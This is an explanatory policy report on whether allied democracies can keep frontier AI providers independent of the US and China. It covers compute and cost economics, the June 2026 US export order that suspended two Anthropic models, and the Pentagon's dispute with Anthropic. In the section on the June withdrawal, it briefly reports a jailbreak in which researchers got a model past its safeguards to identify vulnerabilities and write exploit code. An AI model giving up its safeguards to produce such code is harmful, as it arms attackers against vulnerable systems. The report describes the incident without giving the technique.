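# Whether allied democracies can sustain several frontier AI providers of their own alongside the United States and China

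## Who supplies frontier AI and what an independent supplier needs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or come close to the best in the world at the time. A provider is an organisation that trains its own large general-purpose models and supplies them to others. In late 2026, the providers with the most capable models are all American, and a group of Chinese companies is some months behind. Governments, armies and firms in other countries buy access to these models over the internet or download those offered for free.

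Some researchers and officials want the allied democracies other than the United States to keep frontier AI providers of their own, preferably several, so that no single company or government could cut off their supply. These countries, here called the democratic bloc, are chiefly the EU states, the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Critics reply that the cost would far exceed the benefit, and that these countries would do better to bargain for guaranteed access or adapt existing models. Much of the dispute concerns middle powers, which some call bridge powers, meaning countries with real AI resources but no frontier provider.

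### The leading providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all based in California, lead the field. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of general capability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Meta and xAI are the other large American developers. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (which makes GLM), Alibaba and Xiaomi.

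The Chinese companies matter to everyone else largely because they release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. How far these models trail the closed American ones depends on how the gap is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. By this method, on 3 December 2026 the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate.

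Those figures probably understate how far open models lag. Raschka points out that companies may hold stronger models than they have released, and open models do worse on some kinds of test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

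The democratic bloc's best model is further behind. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that Large 4, from the French company Mistral, was the highest-ranked model from outside the United States and China, but that open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all outscored it. A European buyer who cares only about quality can therefore download a better Chinese model for free, so the case for a provider in the bloc has to rest on other grounds, such as control, security or trust.

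A test based on inputs gives the same result. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, the same threshold as a Californian law. As of 30 July 2026, before Large 4 appeared, both Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere fell below it. The bloc does train some notable models, though. By the Korean science ministry's count, South Korea produced eight of the models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

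### What a provider needs

The scarcest input is chips. Training a large model takes many thousands of specialised processors working together, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply. Stanford HAI (2026) calculated in its AI Index that Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves, and China's Huawei supplies a small but growing share. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the leading designs.

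The chips need buildings and electricity. The power required to train a frontier model doubles every year, according to the London think tank Chatham House, which says energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the United States. Energy is the input that some middle powers are best placed to supply. Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold climates that cut the cost of cooling, and Canada also has fairly cheap, clean electricity.

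A frontier AI provider needs leading researchers as well as money and chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Meta had struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant chips and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of such people. The paper is optimistic about the bloc's prospects here, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes anyone born in, say, France or India who has spent a whole career in California, so it counts people who might conceivably be lured home and doesn't measure how many would go. Talent has mostly moved the other way. Google, for example, bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million.

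Data is a smaller obstacle, since most of a frontier model's training data is already public on the internet. The expensive part is the data that companies commission privately, such as answers written and graded by specialists. Abecassis and colleagues think countries could share this cost.

Revenue pays for everything else a supplier needs, and the amount it must earn from each user depends on how many users it has. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of inference, which is running the finished model for users, rises roughly in proportion to use. If training costs F, serving one user costs c and there are N users, the provider must earn F/N + c from each to break even. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $50 a year per user to run. A provider with 100 million users would have to earn $60 from each in the first year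 to break even, while one with five million would have to earn $250.

A provider with a small market is thus at a disadvantage that good engineering cannot remove. The disadvantage recurs because this year's frontier model will not be at the frontier next year. Abecassis and colleagues put the leading training run of 2025 at about $480 million, excluding salaries, and projected $6.6 billion for 2028 if the trend held. A provider must also pay for failed runs, experiments and the machines themselves. These costs are their main argument for pooling, since several countries can split the cost of training one model while each pays for its own users' inference.

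Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it.

It is less clear how much revenue is enough. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, yet some of them are only months behind. The literature calls such companies fast followers because they stay a fairly steady distance behind the frontier at lower cost than the leaders.

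### Where the computing power is

Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Abecassis and colleagues put the October 2025 totals at 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the UK). By that count, the United States had nearly fourteen times as much capacity as those six countries together.

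The absolute numbers are far too low. They come from an Epoch AI database of known computing clusters and add up to about 1.4 million, whereas Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million. The proportion missing from the database may also differ between countries. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of all Chinese capacity. That implies a Chinese total of about two million, more than eight times the figure in the October 2025 count.

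A newer estimate uses customs records and domestic production data, so it does not depend on companies disclosing their clusters. In October 2026 Epoch AI calculated that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so, and the democratic bloc's part must be smaller still, because the Gulf states and South-East Asia are building fast. The American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

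The shares also change when the chips are sorted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Some of the capacity located in Europe or Japan therefore belongs to American firms.

However, a country's share of global AI computing power is a poor guide to whether it could support a frontier provider. Most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Abecassis and colleagues credit the EU with about 5% of global capacity. If that share holds for Stanford HAI's larger total, the EU has some 850,000 H100 equivalents, but these chips are spread across many sites and owners and are busy with other work. Jupiter, Germany's flagship public supercomputer,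 has 24,000 chips. No single developer in the EU controls a large block of chips, which is a problem of money and organisation as much as of total supply.

Delay also makes it harder for latecomers to catch up. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months. A country that keeps buying the same amount of computing power therefore sees its share of new capacity halve every nine months.

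### Two kinds of dependence

A hospital group that runs everything on one company's model has a single-provider dependence, meaning it has no alternative if that company fails, refuses to serve it or raises prices. The group can fix this commercially, with a second contract and software that can switch between models.

Single-jurisdiction dependence is reliance on suppliers, however many, that one government can order to stop serving the buyer. It is much harder to end. A European ministry with contracts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is still exposed to a single American export control, a legal order requiring a government licence before goods, software or services reach foreign persons. In June 2026, one such order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every user, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

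If the same ministry moved all its work to Mistral, it would trade one dependence for the other. The company would be outside American jurisdiction, but the ministry would have no other supplier.

It is not always obvious which government can give the order. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where the activity takes place, and notes that neither link by itself establishes government control. Google's London laboratory, for example, has its staff in Britain and its parent company in California. A provider's need for chips can also expose it to another country's rules. American rules already cover some semiconductor equipment that foreign firms make abroad with American technology, so a provider can have European owners, staff and premises and still need Washington's goodwill to expand.

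### What the question leaves open

People who ask whether the bloc should have its own frontier AI are often asking different things.

A single allied provider would be enough to give buyers a supplier outside American and Chinese jurisdiction. But it would also be a single point of failure, and its host government would gain the same power over its neighbours that they now fear Washington having. Several providers would avoid these problems, but each would have to pay the fixed cost of training from its share of a market smaller than America's.

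The sharpest disagreement is over whether a provider must be at the frontier or only near it. Abecassis and colleagues accept that a near-frontier model may be good enough for many commercial purposes, but they expect frontier states to stop the release of open-weight models once these become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap. Brookings reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Because near-frontier Chinese models cost so little, it sees a weak commercial case for spending heavily to reproduce them, and it argues that middle powers should concentrate on industrial and safety-critical uses where control matters more than price. Both could be right about different buyers, since a six-month delay matters little to an office that summarises documents but a good deal to an agency defending a power grid against attackers who have the newer model. Downloaded weights also offer a security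 that no contract does, because nobody can withdraw them, although a foreign government can still prevent the next version from arriving.

A provider may be a private company, a public body or a joint venture of several states. Private companies move fast and can raise capital abroad, but they can be sold, as DeepMind was by its owners. Abecassis and colleagues favour a joint venture like Airbus or the physics laboratory CERN, and argue that separate national companies would duplicate one another's infrastructure and still fall short. They concede that slow consensus-seeking has hampered some earlier multinational projects.

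An independent supplier also needs chips. Sovereign AI means, roughly, AI capability that a state can keep using and controlling without another state's permission, and authors disagree on whether a model trained on Nvidia hardware qualifies. Abecassis and colleagues explicitly assume continued access to American chips in their plan. If sovereignty requires chips from outside both the American and Chinese systems, no supplier can provide them at present. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main producer outside the American system, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and buying from it would replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China. The risk of relying on American chips is partly offset because American companies could not get their chips built without lithography machines, memory and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings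 considers this mutual dependence a reason for restraint on all sides and advises against using it as a threat. Chips already installed would keep working after an embargo, so a provider that had bought early could continue serving its users for some years while it fell behind the frontier.

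## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order treated allies and adversaries alike, and several allied leaders took it as a reason to find suppliers outside the United States.

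### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against this use. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. US officials had helped to test Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

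The events leading to the withdrawal began with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly phoned the Treasury secretary about it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined a request to fix or withdraw the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

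On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

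Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If they were right, the order took little capability away from attackers.

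Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). By then Anthropic was working on a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with it to extend Mythos 5 to the company's remaining partners, including the foreign ones. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

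### Why allies were not exempt

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau can do this without publishing a rule or consulting anyone outside government. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do, according to S&P Global (2026). The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say.

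The letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

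It is also doubtful that someone abroad who sends a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Four members of the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the order and whether other models had the same capabilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A software company with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the lawsuit did not settle the legal question.

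Lutnick's letter cited concern about diversion to hostile intelligence services, which could conceivably happen through a user in an allied country. But the government could have written an exception for allies. A January 2025 rule on AI models, which the Trump administration later dropped, had an exception for companies headquartered in certain allied countries. The letter had no such exception, and the June exemptions went to named organisations instead of countries.

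Britain asked for a national exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's claim was about as strong as any ally's could be, because its AI Security Institute had tested both models before release. Even an exemption might not have restored service quickly, because Anthropic would still have needed a way to tell British users from other foreign users.

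### Who lost access and how allied leaders reacted

In Britain, hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it overnight. Some companies may not have known they were exposed. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, because these can send requests to a model the company never chose directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey, 2026) says that business and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, as part of a wider argument about dependence in cyber defence.

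The G7 leaders met in France a few days later. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but added that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify afterwards (Gillies and Ma, 2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He asked the United States to share its best models and promised more money for French AI in case it did not. He also discussed access through "trusted partners" with Amodei and other executives (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

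European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that powerful models might need controls but said these should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The order came just as the EU was preparing to join an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supplies, which embarrassed those in Brussels who favoured closer ties. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, also questioned the order, asking on social media how a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China could bar Britain from American models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

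British politicians disagreed about the remedy. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, predicted further restrictions and called for a British model. He thought it would cost millions of pounds, not billions. The minister preferred to build British strength in parts of the AI industry that other countries cannot do without, particularly hardware. Another peer saw no hidden agenda in the American order and pointed out that American companies had also lost access to the models.

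### The argument for diversification

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, supplied much of the theory behind these fears. It argues that global networks, such as those for payments and data, tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can monitor what passes through it or shut others out. The paper calls the second power the chokepoint effect. One of its main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international transfers. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. It did so again in 2018 after the United States restored its sanctions, even though the company is based in Belgium and the EU opposed them.

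Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well. High training costs have concentrated supply in a few companies, and the June letter showed that the US government claimed authority over one of them and had an agency that could act on that claim within hours. The fit is weaker on motive, because Farrell and Newman are mainly interested in coercion and Washington made no known demand of its allies in June. But Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States would use AI as a weapon against its allies.

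The argument for diversification can be set out as follows:

1. Public services, companies and security agencies in the democratic bloc increasingly rely on frontier models and would suffer serious harm if they suddenly lost them.
2. Every frontier provider is subject to the American or the Chinese government.
3. Either government may order a cut-off, and an alliance does not reliably protect a buyer.
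4. Contracts with several companies under one government do not protect a buyer from an order covering them all.
5. Providers under other governments would usually keep running when such an order came.
6. The harm they would prevent is worth more than they would cost.
7. Allied democracies should therefore sustain several frontier providers of their own.

The June order is strong evidence for the third premise. It is much less useful for judging whether the insurance is worth its price, but supporters can look to satellite navigation for that. The American GPS system is free for anyone to use, but the US military controls it and deliberately degraded the civilian signal until May 2000. The EU chose to build its own system, Galileo, rather than rely on GPS. A plan to share the cost with private investors collapsed in 2007, leaving taxpayers with a bill that eventually passed €10 billion, and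 the first services began only in December 2016. Each system can back up the other. When Galileo failed for several days in July 2019, receivers that could use both systems fell back on GPS.

A backup frontier model is harder to maintain than a backup navigation system. A model falls behind within months, whereas a navigation satellite can work for more than a decade. Each new user of a model also needs more computing power, but a satellite can serve another user at no extra cost. A phone can receive GPS and Galileo signals at once, but a company that switches models has to retest the software it built around the old one. Even Galileo was not fully independent. In 2024, with Europe's new rocket running late, the EU paid the American company SpaceX to launch four Galileo satellites.

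### A worked example

Some invented probabilities show why the number of governments can matter more than the number of companies. Suppose that in any year each provider has a 2% chance of failing for reasons of its own, each government has a 4% chance of ordering a cut-off that stops all the providers under it, and these events are independent.

A buyer with two providers under the same government loses both if the government orders a cut-off, or if it does not and both companies fail anyway:

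0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02² ≈ 0.0404, or 4.04%.

If the two providers are under different governments, each stops with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.96) = 0.0592. The chance that both stop in the same year is:

0.0592² ≈ 0.0035, or 0.35%.

The first buyer can expect to lose everything about once in 25 years, and the second about once in 285 years. Adding more companies under the same government barely reduces the first buyer's annual risk, which cannot fall below 4%.

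The same arithmetic gives less support to having several providers in the bloc. A buyer with one American and one allied provider already has a risk of 0.35%. Adding a third provider, under a third government, would lower the risk to about 0.02%. That is a reduction of a third of a percentage point, compared with 3.7 points for the first allied provider. The stronger reason for having several is to keep any one ally from controlling the supply.

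The 0.35% risk of losing both providers assumes that they fail independently, and their shared reliance on American chips is the most obvious reason they might not. If there were also a 1% annual chance of an event that stops both, such as a long American embargo on chips and spare parts, the risk would rise to about 1.35%. Washington has already written rules that could link providers in this way. The January 2025 rule applied to certain models trained abroad if the chips were made with American technology or equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A French company that trained a frontier model on such chips could have needed an American licence to export it, unless an exception applied.

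Governments may also act together. If a new model appeared able to disable power grids, Washington might persuade its allies to restrict similar models, or they might do so on their own. Suppose each government still orders a cut-off in 4% of years, but when one does, there is a 50% chance that the other does too. The risk of losing both providers is then about 2.1%, six times the figure for independent governments. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a small provider stays online but lacks the computing power to take on millions of users who have lost access to another provider.

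### How well the argument survives the June episode

The controls lasted only 18 days, and users still had good alternatives in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An allied provider some months behind the frontier would probably have added little. A contract with a second American company would have been enough for most buyers, because Lutnick's letter named only one company's models. The worked example, by contrast, assumes that a government orders every company under its authority to stop.

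But there are signs that a wider order is possible. On 26 June, another American developer released its new models to only a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the distribution of their models if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing them before release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers must expect that the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning. Lutnick had imposed the June controls "until further notice", so no one knew on 12 June that they would be brief.

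The value of an alternative provider depends largely on how long a cut-off lasts and what still works in the meantime. Suppose losing all frontier models would cost the bloc $100 billion. Moving from two providers under one government to two under separate governments reduces the risk of that loss by about 3.7 percentage points, which is worth about $3.7 billion a year. That is a little over half of the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a single leading training run in 2028, though a provider would also earn money from its users. If older models kept working and the loss were only $10 billion, the benefit would fall to $370 million a year. The case for paying for an alternative is therefore much stronger if the threat is a long, broad cut-off than if it is a repeat of June.

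Even a short gap in access could do more harm to cyber defence as models improve. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier models are becoming part of how countries protect critical infrastructure. They concede that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. They also think building a sovereign alternative is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states.

American companies' need for foreign customers gives Washington good reason not to drive them away, but it did not prevent the controls, even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a valuation of $965 billion. It may help to explain why the controls ended quickly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for allies to build on American technology. Macron warned that American companies could lose value if they switched off access, and Anthropic told prospective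 shareholders that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Commercial pressure also works only if customers can switch to another provider. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might drift towards homegrown models, but judged that Europe had "no real answer". A credible allied provider would make customers' threat to leave more believable, so it could be useful even when nobody needed it as a backup. Critics of building one would rather use the companies' interest in foreign sales to negotiate guaranteed access.

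Finally, a European government could switch off a European provider. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and national governments have their own export controls. Allies have used such powers against one another in an emergency, as when Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine to Australia in March 2021 under an EU export scheme. If the French government shut off a French provider, French voters could at least remove that government. An Australian ministry that relied on the provider would have no such recourse. A second EU provider would protect the ministry only partly, because both would be subject to the same EU rules, so it would do better with suppliers in, say, France and South Korea.

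## Two military buyers and their suppliers: the Pentagon and the French armed forces

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, can buy frontier AI from several American companies. The French armed forces have one domestic provider, Mistral, whose models trail the frontier. This difference matters most when a buyer has a dispute with a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in February 2026.

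### The dispute over permitted uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records much of what followed. Anthropic gave these agencies more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

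In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei, its chief executive, defended these by arguing that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans.

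The Pentagon objected less to these particular limits than to a supplier setting any limits. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials who needed an exception to call the company in real time for permission. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty when a critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a serious worry for a buyer with only one supplier, but much less so if the buyer can switch to another.

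When the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February, he said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

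Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

### The designation and the courts

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive systems. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, passed in 2010 and 2018 (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026). Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, which have disagreed.

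In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation made under the 2010 law in March and struck it down on 27 August. That law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism of the government, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

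In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the 2018 law, refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation because it was reluctant to manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

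On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, citing three rulings in the executive's favour that it had reversed since 2018. Until it agrees, the exclusion under the 2018 law keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain despite its win in California.

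The California case also clarified what a supplier can do to a military customer. Michael had first claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The government's lawyers then argued that the danger was that Anthropic might tamper with future versions before delivering them.

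A military that has a model installed on its own systems therefore does not lose it immediately if the supplier withdraws, but it does not get the next version. The companies and hospitals that lost Fable 5 in June had no copy of their own because they used it over the internet. Where a model runs can matter as much as how many suppliers the buyer has.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had been trying to avoid relying on one company. In July 2025 it signed agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Yet in September 2026 Michael said that one of its mistakes was being "solely reliant on one model", as *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* reported (Vincent, 2026). He was probably referring to classified work, since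 Google's Gemini was already on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. Even so, the four contracts had not given Pentagon staff four interchangeable models.

Moving the classified work took more than six months. An order of 5 March gave Pentagon offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said the transition was about 90% complete and that he expected it to be finished by the end of the month. Work on Maven, a Palantir software system that helps commanders analyse data and find targets, had moved months earlier.

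The Pentagon was no quicker to diversify its suppliers for unclassified work. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, along with xAI's Grok. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes months of security testing beforehand. The platform is open to about three million military and civilian staff, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

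Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he had helped to remove Claude and so had a strong interest in praising its replacements. One official was less positive, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes using Claude on a home computer. The official complained mostly about the platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the models to their email, and adding suppliers would not fix those problems.

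The government also found one Anthropic product hard to give up. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, intended for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. So even a buyer with several other domestic suppliers can want the model that is best at a particular task.

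### The French agreement with Mistral

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. Such an agreement sets the terms for later orders without committing the buyer to a fixed amount. This one lets all the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public bodies linked to the ministry obtain models, software and technical help from Mistral. One of these bodies is the CEA, which designs France's nuclear warheads. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, runs the agreement.

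The models are to run on French infrastructure so that the ministry keeps control of its data. If they run on the ministry's own machines, the ministry also has a working copy of the weights. Anyone can download the weights of many Mistral models. The ministry's control is less clear for versions that Mistral might train further on military data, because the right to copy or modify those would depend on the contract. The ministry's announcement did not link the agreement to any particular weapon or operation.

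The French arrangement still includes American suppliers. In 2024 the armed forces ministry chose the French telecoms company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise to supply its classified AI supercomputer, which uses Nvidia chips. An American embargo could prevent France from replacing those chips or adding more.

A Mistral model on a French military server would keep running after an American order like the one in June. But the ministry could not have dealt with Mistral as Hegseth dealt with Anthropic, because no French company of similar standing could take over if Mistral refused to allow a particular use. The ministry would have to negotiate, keep using the copies it had, or requisition the company's services, as French law allows for defence. It could also buy from an American company and accept the dependence it had wanted to avoid.

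### Which risks a second supplier removes

When a supplier refuses a use, a domestic alternative is usually enough. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But the alternative must accept the use that the original supplier refused, and other companies may refuse it too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse. If their employers had taken the same position, the Pentagon's four contracts might have been little more useful than one. A foreign provider would help only if it were more permissive.

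A second domestic provider also reduces the disruption when the buyer's own government bans a supplier. The US Treasury and the State Department had no dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, but both began cutting off Claude within days of Trump's order. Their staff could keep working with another American model if they had one. A foreign provider offers no more protection than a second domestic one, because a government that can ban a domestic company can generally ban a foreign one too.

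If a foreign government cuts off supply, however, the buyer needs a provider outside that government's jurisdiction. The Pentagon faces little of this risk with AI models because the leading providers are American. France has a domestic provider, but an ally without one must buy from abroad.

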